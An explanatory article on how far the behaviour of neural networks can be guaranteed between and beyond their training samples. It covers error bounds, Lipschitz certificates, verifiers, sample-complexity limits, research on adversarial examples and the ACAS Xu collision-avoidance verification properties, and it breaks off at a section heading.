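# Neural networks between and beyond their training points: how far their behaviour can be guaranteed

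## Background: networks, samples and the inputs between them

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. A computer adjusts the function's internal constants until it fits a collection of examples. Engineers use neural networks to recognise objects in camera images, forecast quantities and steer machines. Time and data limit how many inputs they can check, and a camera image can take far more values than anyone could try, so a network in use will meet inputs on which nobody has checked it. Researchers in the verification, robustness and safety assurance of neural networks study what people can know about a network's behaviour on those inputs, and how confidently they can know it.

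### What a network computes

The simplest kind of neural network, the feedforward network, works in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by constants called weights, adds further constants called biases, and passes every sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The results go to the next layer. A ReLU layer therefore computes max(0, Wz + b), where z is the list of incoming numbers, W the matrix of weights and b the list of biases. The final layer often omits the ReLU so that outputs can be negative.

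Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to do by hand. It has two inputs and three ReLU units, and it computes

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

The last two terms add up to x₂ whatever its sign, so the whole expression equals the larger of the two inputs. For the input (3, 2) the units give 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 3.

Bollig also gives a second network of the same shape, with weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and 0.97, which look much more like the result of training. It approximates the maximum for some inputs, returning 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). For (−5, −5), however, all three ReLU units give zero, so the network returns its final bias, 0.07, instead of −5. A person can find this error by hand in a network with nine weights and a few biases, but working networks can have millions of these parameters.

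Both examples are regression networks, whose output is a quantity and whose error is the distance from the right value. A classification network has one output for each category and assigns the input to the category with the highest output, so its answer is either right or wrong. The label changes only when a different category's output becomes the highest, which a small change in the outputs can cause and a large one may not.

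Training starts from samples, which are inputs paired with the correct outputs. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, and the training procedure changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss on the samples. Since a network could do well on those samples by memorising them, engineers measure its performance on a separate set, the test set, which they hold back from training. A good test result is evidence that the network has learned something that applies to new inputs of the same kind.

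### Average error and worst-case error

The average error on a test set estimates the expected loss, which is the average loss over all possible inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. If a classifier's loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the probability that it mislabels a randomly drawn input. Worst-case error is the largest error anywhere in a stated region, however rare the input that produces it.

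Average error is a legitimate measure in safety work. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) equates a classifier's average error with the probability of failure on demand, a reliability measure in the functional-safety standard IEC 61508. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) proves the corresponding equality for two-class networks and derives a requirement for the learned component in its example: an average error of at most 0.124, or about one input in eight. The average depends on the true distribution of inputs, which the 2025 paper concedes may not be known exactly.

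Even with the right distribution, the average error rate doesn't determine which inputs the errors fall on. A component can meet a limit of one error in eight whether its errors are scattered or cover every input in a region that contains an eighth of the inputs. Suppose a much better network misreads only one picture in 10,000, but all the misread pictures show the same junction in low sun. A car that arrives there when the sun is low will get a false reading from frame after frame, even though the average is correct.

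A safety argument therefore also needs worst-case statements, because one bad input can be enough to do the harm, and the inputs met in service need not follow the frequencies of the test set. Weather changes the inputs, and an attacker can look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and on purpose so that the network errs. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, name face-recognition logins, and any use where the inputs drift away from the training distribution, as cases where average accuracy is not sufficient. Sampling is a poor way to find the worst case, though, because the largest error among the tested inputs is only a lower bound on the largest error over all inputs.

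### The error bound for a table

Conventional engineering has long derived worst-case guarantees from finitely many values. For example, a table can list f(x) = x² at whole numbers, with straight lines used to estimate the values in between. At 1.5, the neighbouring entries are 1 and 4, so the table gives 2.5, while the true value is 2.25, an error of 0.25. Between any neighbouring whole numbers n and n + 1, the error is (x − n)(n + 1 − x), which is largest halfway, where it is again 0.25. The error therefore never exceeds 0.25 at any of the infinitely many points between the tabulated ones.

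Patera and Yano (2014), in *Interpolation*, a set of lecture notes for mechanical engineers, give the general rule:

error ≤ (h² / 8) × M,

where h is the spacing of the entries and M is the largest size of the second derivative, which measures how sharply the function curves. For x² the second derivative is 2 everywhere, and with h = 1 the rule yields 0.25. Halving the spacing cuts the bound to a quarter.

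Patera and Yano's table lists the speed of sound in air every 10 kelvin from 230 K to 310 K. The speed is very nearly proportional to the square root of the temperature, so the curvature between entries can be calculated. With the constants they quote, the error from drawing a straight line between neighbouring entries is below 0.02 metres per second over the whole table. This is less than the error from rounding each entry to one decimal place, which can be as large as 0.05 metres per second. If the square-root law holds, an engineer can add these two limits to bound the total error and use the table at 248 K without having taken a measurement there.

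All of this depends on the limit on curvature, which cannot be worked out from the table's entries. The function x² + 10 sin²(πx) equals x² at every whole number, so it produces the same table. At 1.5 its value is 12.25, but interpolating from the table still gives 2.5. The rule still holds, since M is now nearly 200 and the bound about 25, but someone who had only the table could not tell which bound applied. Where a function jumps, there may be no useful bound at all. Patera and Yano give the example of a function that is 0 below one third and 1 from there on. However often one halves the spacing, the jump falls inside some interval, and the straight-line error next to it stays at two thirds. Classification labels jump in this way at the border between two categories.

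A trained network does not supply the missing assumption by itself. The values read from a table follow a straight line between entries, but a network can bend between its samples, and standard training, which reduces the loss at the samples, sets no explicit limit on how sharply. The function that the network is meant to imitate usually has no equivalent of the square-root law either. For example, no formula determines how quickly "contains a pedestrian" may change as the pixels change. Berner and colleagues note that a function can take arbitrary values between its samples unless something more is known about it. They also prove that, for broad classes of ReLU networks, the number of samples needed to guarantee accuracy at every input grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

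### Interpolation, exact fitting and extrapolation

Interpolation in a table matches every entry and also gives values for inputs between entries. In machine learning these are separate properties, but the literature uses "interpolation" for both. *Overfitting or perfect fitting* (2018) uses "interpolate" for models that fit their training data perfectly. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use the word for the position of a new input relative to the training inputs, and warn readers not to confuse this with the "interpolation regime" of zero training loss.

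It is better to use separate terms for exact fitting and interpolation. Exact fitting means zero error on the training data. Interpolation is prediction at an input inside the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. Extrapolation is prediction at an input outside the hull. On a line, the hull is the stretch from the smallest sample to the largest. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the samples. If the training inputs are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), the point (3, 3) lies inside the hull. The point (8, 8) lies outside it, even though each of its coordinates is well within the sampled range.

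The hull depends only on where the samples lie. As *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) points out, a training set has a hull whether or not the model fits it. Readers therefore have to find out whether the claim that a network "interpolates its data" refers to the hull or to exact fitting. Exact fitting means only that the network makes no errors on its training samples, which doesn't tell us where the next input will fall.

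Predictions can also be unreliable inside the hull. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) suggests that prediction is harder outside the hull in most practical cases, but that a model may do better at a point just outside it, close to known samples, than at a point inside it where samples are sparse. Balestriero and colleagues argue that new inputs almost never fall inside the hull when the data has more than about a hundred dimensions.

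### Distances, regions and certificates

If the hull is too coarse a guide, one can instead try to prove a claim about a specific region of inputs. This requires a measure of distance between inputs, and two are common. The maximum norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, and the Euclidean norm is the straight-line length. From (0, 0) to (3, 4), the distance is 4 in the maximum norm and 5 in the Euclidean norm. The gap can be much wider in higher dimensions. If every pixel of a 784-pixel picture changes by 0.01, the distance is 0.01 in the maximum norm and 0.28 in the Euclidean norm, so a robustness figure means little unless the norm is stated.

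A perturbation set is the set of changed inputs that a claim covers, usually all inputs within a distance ε of a given input. If distance is measured in the maximum norm, the set is a box. For the input (3, 2) and ε = 0.1, it contains every pair whose first number is between 2.9 and 3.1 and whose second is between 1.9 and 2.1. The usual claim for a classifier is local robustness, which *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines as the correct label at every point in such a set. Local robustness does not imply that the set covers the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work.

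The Lipschitz constant of a function over a region is the largest ratio of output change to input change there. For x² between 1 and 2 it is 4, the slope at x = 2. For the maximum of two numbers, with input changes measured in the maximum norm, it is 1, because changing each number by at most 0.1 changes their maximum by at most 0.1.

Lipschitz constants give a counterpart to the table rule. Suppose a network has error e at some sample, and let L be the network's Lipschitz constant and K that of the true function. At distance d from the sample, the network's output has changed by at most L × d and the true value by at most K × d, so the error there is at most e + (L + K) × d. This bound is cruder than the curvature rule. In the table of squares, it allows an error of 3.5 at 1.5, where the actual error is 0.25. But it still holds when ReLU units put creases into a function, where no second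 derivative exists.

L is a property of the network and can in principle be bounded from the weights, but K is a property of the world. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) have to assume that K is known in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, where they construct error bounds that grow with the distance to the nearest relevant sample. They distinguish their aim from that of most verification tools, which bound the network's output over a region but not how far that output is from the unknown truth. For example, a proof that a label stays constant over a box does not establish that the label is correct throughout the box.

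A certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee with a stated confidence, that a property holds over a set of inputs. Bollig's maximum network outputs 3 at (3, 2), and its Lipschitz constant gives a certificate that the output is at least 2.9 everywhere in the box with ε = 0.1. A counterexample is an input in the set at which the property fails. The input (2.95, 2) is a counterexample to the stronger claim that the output is at least 3 everywhere in the box.

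Programs that search for such proofs are called verifiers. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved; one that accepted "at least 3" in the example would be unsound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Suppose a verifier works out the range of each of the three ReLU units over the box separately and then adds the ranges. The first unit lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the second between 1.9 and 2.1, and the third is zero, so the verifier bounds the output between 2.7 and 3.3. These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the true claim that the output is at least 2.8. The verifier is therefore sound but incomplete, and it should return "unknown" for this claim.

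Definitions of soundness and completeness vary slightly. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, count a false report of a violation as a failure of completeness, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts a spurious counterexample as a failure of soundness. Both agree on the point that matters most for safety, which is that when a sound verifier reports a property as proved, the property holds for every input in the set. All the methods that Liu and colleagues survey are sound in this sense, and several give up completeness to run faster.

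## Why good results at sampled points do not settle the points between

Berner and colleagues trained a feedforward network to approximate the function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x), a smooth, wavy curve, from 1,000 samples spread uniformly over the input range. The average error was 0.0028, but the largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. Given that average, the error can be 0.1 or more on at most 2.8% of the range, so twenty random test points would more likely than not miss all of those inputs.

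In 8,640 further trainings, the target was itself a randomly chosen ReLU network, so another network could in principle reproduce it exactly. In one dimension, the largest error seemed to stop falling as the number of samples grew. In one case with 100 samples, the largest error was about eleven times the average, because the target had narrow spikes that fell between the samples.

### How many samples any method would need

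The same kind of spike is behind the theorem that Berner and colleagues prove. Suppose all that anyone knows about the target is that it is some ReLU network with d inputs between 0 and 1, L layers at most 3d units wide, and no weight or bias larger than c in size. A learning method may look up the target's value at m inputs, and must then return a function that is within ε of the target at every input. If the method succeeds for every target of this kind, then

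m ≥ (Ω / (32dε))^d, where Ω = c^L × (3d)^(L−1) / 48.

For an accuracy of ε = 1/1024 this simplifies to

m ≥ 2^d × c^(dL) × (3d)^(d(L−2)).

With 15 inputs, seven layers and weights no larger than 2, the formula gives about 10^160 samples, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. These networks are small, with 45 units per layer and about 11,000 weights and biases.

The proof uses networks that output zero everywhere except for a bump inside one small cube, which can be anywhere. If the cubes are small enough, m samples cannot hit all of them. When every sample returns zero, a method cannot distinguish a function with a bump in an unsampled cube from one with no bump, so its answer will be wrong by at least half the bump's height for one of the two. The number of cubes that fit side by side grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and larger weights and more layers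 allow taller bumps. Choosing samples at random does not help. Neither does basing each sample on earlier results, since these are all zero until a sample lands in the cube containing the bump.

This is a worst case over a class of functions. Every learning method does badly on at least one function in the class, but Berner and colleagues leave open whether it does as badly on a typical one. Their result covers only ReLU networks, and they think their bounds could be tightened. If a low average error is enough, the number of samples need only grow polynomially with the number of inputs.

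If enough is known about the target function beforehand, the samples can determine it everywhere. For example, values at m distinct points determine a polynomial in one variable if its degree is known to be below m. Anyone who claims accuracy at every input therefore has to say what they know about the target besides the samples, and how they know it.

### Covering the input space

A limit on steepness is about the least one could usefully know. The earlier bound for a single input, based on its distance from a sample, extends to the whole input domain if every input has a sample within distance r. Call the network f and the target g, with Lipschitz constants Lf and Lg, and let e be the largest error at any sample. For an input x whose nearest sample is s,

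|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(s)| + |f(s) − g(s)| + |g(s) − g(x)| ≤ Lf·r + e + Lg·r.

The error is therefore at most e + (Lf + Lg)r everywhere.

In the wavy example, the slope of the target never exceeds 34. If 1,000 samples were evenly spaced on an interval of length 1, no input would be more than 0.0005 from a sample, so the target would contribute at most 0.017 to the bound. The network would contribute 0.0005 × Lf, and standard training sets no limit on Lf.

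The argument holds in any number of dimensions, but the number of samples needed soon becomes impossibly large. If the unit cube is divided into cells of side 0.1 with a sample at the centre of each, r is 0.05 in the maximum norm. If both Lipschitz constants are 1, the error is then at most 0.1 above the sample error. This takes 10 samples in one dimension, 100,000 in five and 10 billion in ten. No other arrangement achieves the same r with fewer samples, because in d dimensions each sample covers a box of volume 0.1^d and the boxes have to fill a volume of 1. For a 784-pixel picture, even splitting each pixel's range in two produces about 10^236 cells.

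Berner and colleagues obtain their upper bound on the error similarly, by using one constant value around each sample. In ten dimensions, halving that bound takes 1,024 times as many samples.

So the method is practical for a controller with five inputs and a fast simulator, but infeasible for one that takes camera images. One might hope to cover only the tiny part of the space of possible images that real photographs fill, but the guarantee would then apply only to that part, and someone would have to define it. In classification, the true label jumps between classes, so it has no Lipschitz constant. One has to assume instead that the label stays the same within a distance r of each sample.

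### The pieces of a ReLU network

Trained networks may be simple enough between samples that such dense sampling is unnecessary. A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its units switches between zero and a positive output, because each layer then only multiplies and adds. Its graph therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. Bollig's maximum network, for instance, has two pieces, one on each side of the line where its inputs are equal.

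Each of a network's N ReLU units is either active or inactive, so the network has at most 2^N linear pieces. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) show in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* how deep networks can produce very large numbers of pieces by folding their input. Sixteen units in one layer can divide an input's range into 16 equal segments and map them all onto the same interval, like pleats in folded paper. Any change of slope that the next layer makes within that interval then appears in all 16 segments.

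A network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units, 96 units in total, can divide its input space into 34.7 million pieces. The first layer can fold each input into 16 segments, which divides the space into 256 squares and maps them all onto one another. The second layer can repeat the fold, which brings the count to 65,536 squares. The 32 units of the last layer can then cut each square into 529 pieces.

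Trained networks fall far short of this. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, trained a network of exactly this shape to memorise random points with random labels, a task where more regions should help. Their theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions for random starting weights, and the network started with about that many. After 2,000 passes through the data, the number had grown only by a small factor.

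The reason appears to be that folding needs very exact weights. A companion paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), starts from a known construction that makes a sawtooth with 2^n teeth from only 3n + 4 units. Adding modest random noise to the weights removed most of the linear pieces. The paper also counts the pieces along straight lines through the input space of networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. The number of pieces stayed close to the number of units throughout training.

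This result about shape is encouraging, but it gives little support to a safety argument, because the covering bound depends on how steep the pieces are, and their number does not limit their steepness. The number of inputs also matters. For a network with 192 units and 784 inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound on the average number of regions per unit of volume is 2^192, or about 6 × 10^57, and nobody could check that many one at a time. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) points out that the evidence comes from small networks and that researchers dispute whether the density of pieces is the right measure of complexity.

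The creases are also close to the data. Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance from an input to the nearest crease was between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For 192 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. Changing every pixel of an MNIST picture by 0.01 moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.28, which is much farther.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

A network that does well on test pictures can still fail on pictures almost identical to them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, when it was still reasonable to assume otherwise. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a trained network label it differently. They succeeded with every picture they tried, on networks for handwritten digits and for photographs, and the changes were hard to see. They called the altered pictures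 adversarial examples.

One network trained to recognise digits had a test error of 2%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel raised this only to 2.6%, but changes chosen to cause errors, with a typical size of 0.062 per pixel, raised it to 100%. Testing with random noise alone would have made the network look very stable.

The changes also caused errors in other networks, so the weakness was not just an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on digits that shared no pictures with the first network's training set. Changes made for the first network and enlarged to 0.1 gave the second an error rate of 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

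Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability. A random draw would almost never land in a pocket, but virtually every test picture would have one nearby, much as every real number has a rational number near it. The researchers said they did not deeply understand how often adversarial examples occur.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in output, so adversarial examples can occur without unusual pockets in the input space. Suppose a unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input with a positive weight rises by ε and every input with a negative weight falls by ε, each change pushes the sum the same way. If the weights have an average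 size of m, the sum moves by ε × m × n. With 1,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and changes of 0.01, it moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. With ten inputs, the same average weight size and the same change to each input, it would move by only 0.01.

The same arithmetic explains why random noise is so harmless. If each input goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel. With 1,000 weights of size 0.1, the sum typically moves by about 0.03. A move of 1 would be more than 30 standard deviations, which no realistic amount of random testing would produce.

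Linear models have no folds or pockets, so they are a good test of this account, and they are just as vulnerable. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that average changes of 0.062 made one linear digit classifier fail on every training picture, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model that told threes from sevens with an error of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error to 99%. People can still read such pictures, because the pixels in the originals are nearly all black or white.

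The linear explanation was generally accepted by 2016, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), which proposed a rival one. For deep networks, the linear explanation also requires the network to be nearly linear between a picture and its altered version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly with a method that finds every crease along a line through the input space. The two pictures lay on different linear pieces, and the line between them crossed more creases than a line in a random direction. The linear explanation therefore shows that high dimension alone is enough to produce adversarial examples, but it does not describe how a deep network behaves between the two pictures.

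### Patterns that help but break easily

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that linearity also explained why independently trained networks fail on the same altered pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that the networks have all learned real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any number computed from the input, and call it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if a small, well-chosen change to the input can destroy or reverse that correlation. Training rewards any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not a person can see it, and a network that relies on non-robust features will have adversarial examples.

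In their main experiment, they took the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and altered each one slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different category. They then labelled each picture with that category. To a person, the pictures look mislabelled, such as a dog with the label "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

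The new network got 63.3% right when the false categories were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training. If the alterations were meaningless, it should have done no better than chance, or 10%. In a harder version, each category had one fixed false label, so anything visible in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer, and the network still got 43.7% right. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs.

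Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples arise in this way, and they cite a construction of some that do not. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how many of each kind there are. They attacked one network and ran the altered pictures through four others of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. If the alteration also shifts the average output of the four, it has probably changed a pattern that belongs to the data. If that average hardly changes, the alteration has exploited a quirk of the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

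On CIFAR-10, a sizable share of the successful attacks that made very small changes were bugs, while most of those that made larger changes worked through predictive patterns. Crawford and colleagues warn that there is probably no sharp line between the two kinds of attack, and that their measure may fail where training runs differ a lot.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated another of the 2019 experiments, in which Ilyas and colleagues had filtered the training pictures to keep only robust features, so that ordinary training would yield a robust network. The filtered pictures did yield some robustness, but much less than training on adversarial examples. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the network trained on filtered pictures was right 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the one trained on adversarial examples. Crawford's group attributes the gap to non-robust features that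 the filtering had left in.

A designer who compares the answers of two independently trained networks can expect to catch many bugs, but may miss errors that come from patterns in the data, because both networks may have learned the same patterns.

### The size of a network and the smoothness of its fit

A network may also be rough because it is too small. Bubeck and Sellke prove a result of this kind in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training samples in d dimensions, and fits them so closely that it reproduces part of the random noise in the labels. Then, leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

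√(nd / p).

In many settings, about n parameters are enough to fit n samples with d input dimensions exactly, but the network's Lipschitz constant is then at least of order √d. Keeping this constant from growing with d takes about n × d parameters. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels each, so by this rule a network with 60,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant at least of order 28, and a smooth fit would take about 47 million parameters.

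The proof assumes that the inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, which makes the values of any function with Lipschitz constant L cluster tightly around their average, and more tightly as d grows. The probability that a given function of this kind fits the noise in n labels is then roughly exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains in effect about exp(p) different functions, so for at least one of them to fit the noise, p has to be at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the law.

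The theorem applies only when the labels contain noise and the network fits that noise. It shows that a network below the required size cannot be smooth, but it does not guarantee that a larger one will be. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to inputs that do not satisfy the clustering condition, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends it to networks with several outputs and to samples that depend on earlier ones, among other cases.

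The 2026 paper also gives the bound's constants, including a factor of 1/512 that would reduce the 28 for MNIST to a guaranteed value far below 1. The law therefore describes how roughness scales with size, but it does not give a useful value for assessing a particular network.

In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) reach a harsher conclusion for certain two-category problems. If the number of layers and units is fixed in advance and the data set is large enough, then with high probability some network of that design labels every training and validation point correctly. But every network of that design, however it is trained, fails close to some of the data points, and the same tiny change to at most two coordinates causes the failure at all of those points. Yet there is a network with different dimensions that is correct at every data point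 and in a small neighbourhood around each.

They conclude that training on adversarial examples cannot solve such problems while the design stays fixed, and that more data can make them worse. In their proof, the successful network relies on a feature that correlates well with the label but is unstable, which agrees with what Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. They also prove that standard training problems can have near-optimal networks as solutions that no algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute with a probability above one half.

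The theorem's practical importance is less clear. It covers an infinite collection of problems, but Bastounis and colleagues construct these problems and do not show that recognising pedestrians is one of them. The theorem also requires a lot of data, at least 6.8 million samples times an unspecified constant for the network with three layers of 32 units. The stable alternative is guaranteed to be stable only within a distance that shrinks with the fourth power of the number of samples. With 10,000 samples, that distance is at most of order 10^−16. The theorem does rule out the general claim that a suitable training procedure will find a stable network of any given size whenever a stable network exists.

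### How smooth networks are near real data

There is, however, a reasonable case that trained networks mostly behave well around the inputs they receive in practice. The digit network of Szegedy and colleagues lost less than one percentage point of accuracy under random noise larger than the adversarial changes. They reported 51% accuracy even when the noise was so strong that the digits were hardly readable. Hanin and Rolnick's networks had about as many pieces after training as before, so training had not filled the space between samples with folds.

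In measurements from 2026, Crawford and colleagues also found that some of the failures are themselves fragile. They altered photographs to fool one network but not others like it, then applied small random rotations, crops, flips and colour shifts of the kind used in training. About 86% of the pictures went back to their correct label. Slight camera movement between frames might therefore correct many errors of this type without any special protection. By contrast, about 95% of ordinary adversarial pictures, which were not required to fool only one network, kept their false label after the same transformations.

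Both sides are right because they measure different things. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a network can be correct in nearly every direction from a picture and still be wrong in a few, and random noise almost never points in those few. Random tests can therefore support a claim about electronic noise that affects each pixel independently, but not a claim about every change up to a given size, which must also hold in those few directions.

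It may not be enough for ordinary weather either. Low sun or a dirty lens changes thousands of pixels together, and Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic shows how large the effect can be when many small changes happen to shift the network's output in the same direction. Training with random noise does not solve the problem. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, a network trained with random noise added to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without it.

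## Stating what must hold, and for which inputs

"The network behaves sensibly between the tested conditions" is too vague to prove or refute. To make it precise, an engineer has to choose a set of inputs X and a property P of the output, and then claim:

for all x in X, P holds of f(x).

A single counterexample in X makes this claim false. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, list encoding the requirements as the first activity in verifying a trained model. A proof is useful only if X and P are well chosen, so that choice deserves as much scrutiny as the proof.

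### Types of property

Bollig's second network, which has weights that look trained and roughly computes the maximum of two numbers, is small enough to try out several kinds of claim on. Let X be the set of all pairs of numbers between 0 and 10.

An output bound limits the output over X, for example f(x) ≤ 11 for all x in X. This bound holds because the largest output over X is 10.853, at (10, 0).

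Closeness to a reference g means that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ τ for all x in X. If g is the true maximum and τ is 0.1, the claim is false, because at (10, 0) the network is wrong by 0.853. Someone who had tried only (3, 2) and (4, 9) would have seen errors below 0.05. The reference can also be another network. In Bollig's example, a much smaller classifier can safely replace a large one on X if both assign the same label to every input in X.

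Monotonicity means that the output never falls when a particular input rises. For the first input, the claim is that f(x) ≤ f(x′) for all x and x′ in X with x₁ ≤ x′₁ and x₂ = x′₂. A designer might require this of a network that estimates braking distance from speed. The true maximum is monotone, but Bollig's network is not, because its output falls from 9.026 at (4, 9) to 9.021 at (5, 9). The counterexample is a pair of inputs, and neither violates the claim alone. If such a small fall is harmless, the claim should include a tolerance. Bollig's fairness property also compares pairs of inputs, requiring the same decision for two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features.

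Local robustness applies to a classifier at a given input x₀. If c is the required label and f_j the output for category j, the claim is

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other category j and all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

The definitions differ in which label they use for c. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the correct label, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use whatever label the network assigns to x₀. Under the second definition, a network is locally robust at an image of a stop sign even if it labels every input in the neighbourhood as a speed limit sign.

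### Robustness at a decision boundary

Extending the same claim to the whole domain X would require any two inputs in X within distance δ of each other to get the same label. If X is a box, or any other convex set, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can satisfy this. Suppose a network labels input a "cat" and input b "dog". The straight line from a to b lies in X and can be divided into steps no longer than δ. If no step changed the label, b would be a "cat" too, so at least one step joins two inputs with different labels. This is true for any δ above zero, however accurate the classifier is.

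Katz and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting how much the outputs change instead of the label. They call a network ε-globally-robust if

|f_j(x) − f_j(x′)| ≤ ε for every output j and all x, x′ in X with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ.

Useful classifiers can satisfy this condition because the label can flip near a boundary while the outputs barely change. The condition also gives a simple check for new inputs. If the highest output exceeds the next by more than 2ε, no change of size δ within X can alter the label, because the highest output can fall by at most ε and any other can rise by at most ε. A single global proof would therefore guarantee local robustness at every future input with a large enough margin. Such a proof takes a lot of computation because the verifier has to handle two copies of the network over a large domain, and Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

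Another solution is to require the same label only where the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. This excludes the boundary as long as confidence there stays below the threshold. However, a network that never exceeds the threshold satisfies this requirement but is useless, so the engineer also has to report how often the network exceeds it on real inputs. The same caution applies to the lead of 2ε.

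A third way is to restrict X to regions where the right answer is clear, as most of the properties in the next example do.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft, the ownship, whether to turn to avoid another, the intruder. Its developers originally stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it in the memory of certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

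The system uses seven quantities:

- the distance to the intruder, ρ
- the direction of the intruder, θ, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, ψ, relative to the ownship's heading
- the ownship's speed, v_own
- the intruder's speed, v_int
- the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, τ
- the previous advice

There is one network for each combination of nine values of τ and five kinds of previous advice, so each network needs only the first five quantities as inputs. Each has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

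Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, which accept a continuous range of inputs, and wrote down ten properties to prove. The third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, "clear of conflict" will not have the lowest score. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the inputs it covers are

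1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800,
−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,
3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π,
v_own ≥ 980,
v_int ≥ 960,

and for all of them the scores y must satisfy

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

The property applies to 42 of the networks. It excludes the three for which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last at least 60 seconds.

The inequalities cover far fewer encounters than the sentence in words. The two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so if neither turns, they will meet in less than a second. A proof of this property does not cover the same encounter at 5,000 feet, where a turn would have more time to take effect. The property requires some turn to score better than "clear of conflict", but it doesn't specify the direction.

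The seventh property, by contrast, covers every direction and heading, distances up to 60,760 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. It requires one of the networks never to advise a strong turn when vertical separation will last a long time. The third property covers about one part in 40 million of that range. It is still important, because head-on encounters matter far more than their share of the volume, but ten such properties are far from a complete specification.

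Sometimes the property is wrong. The second property is that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice.

### Choosing the perturbation set

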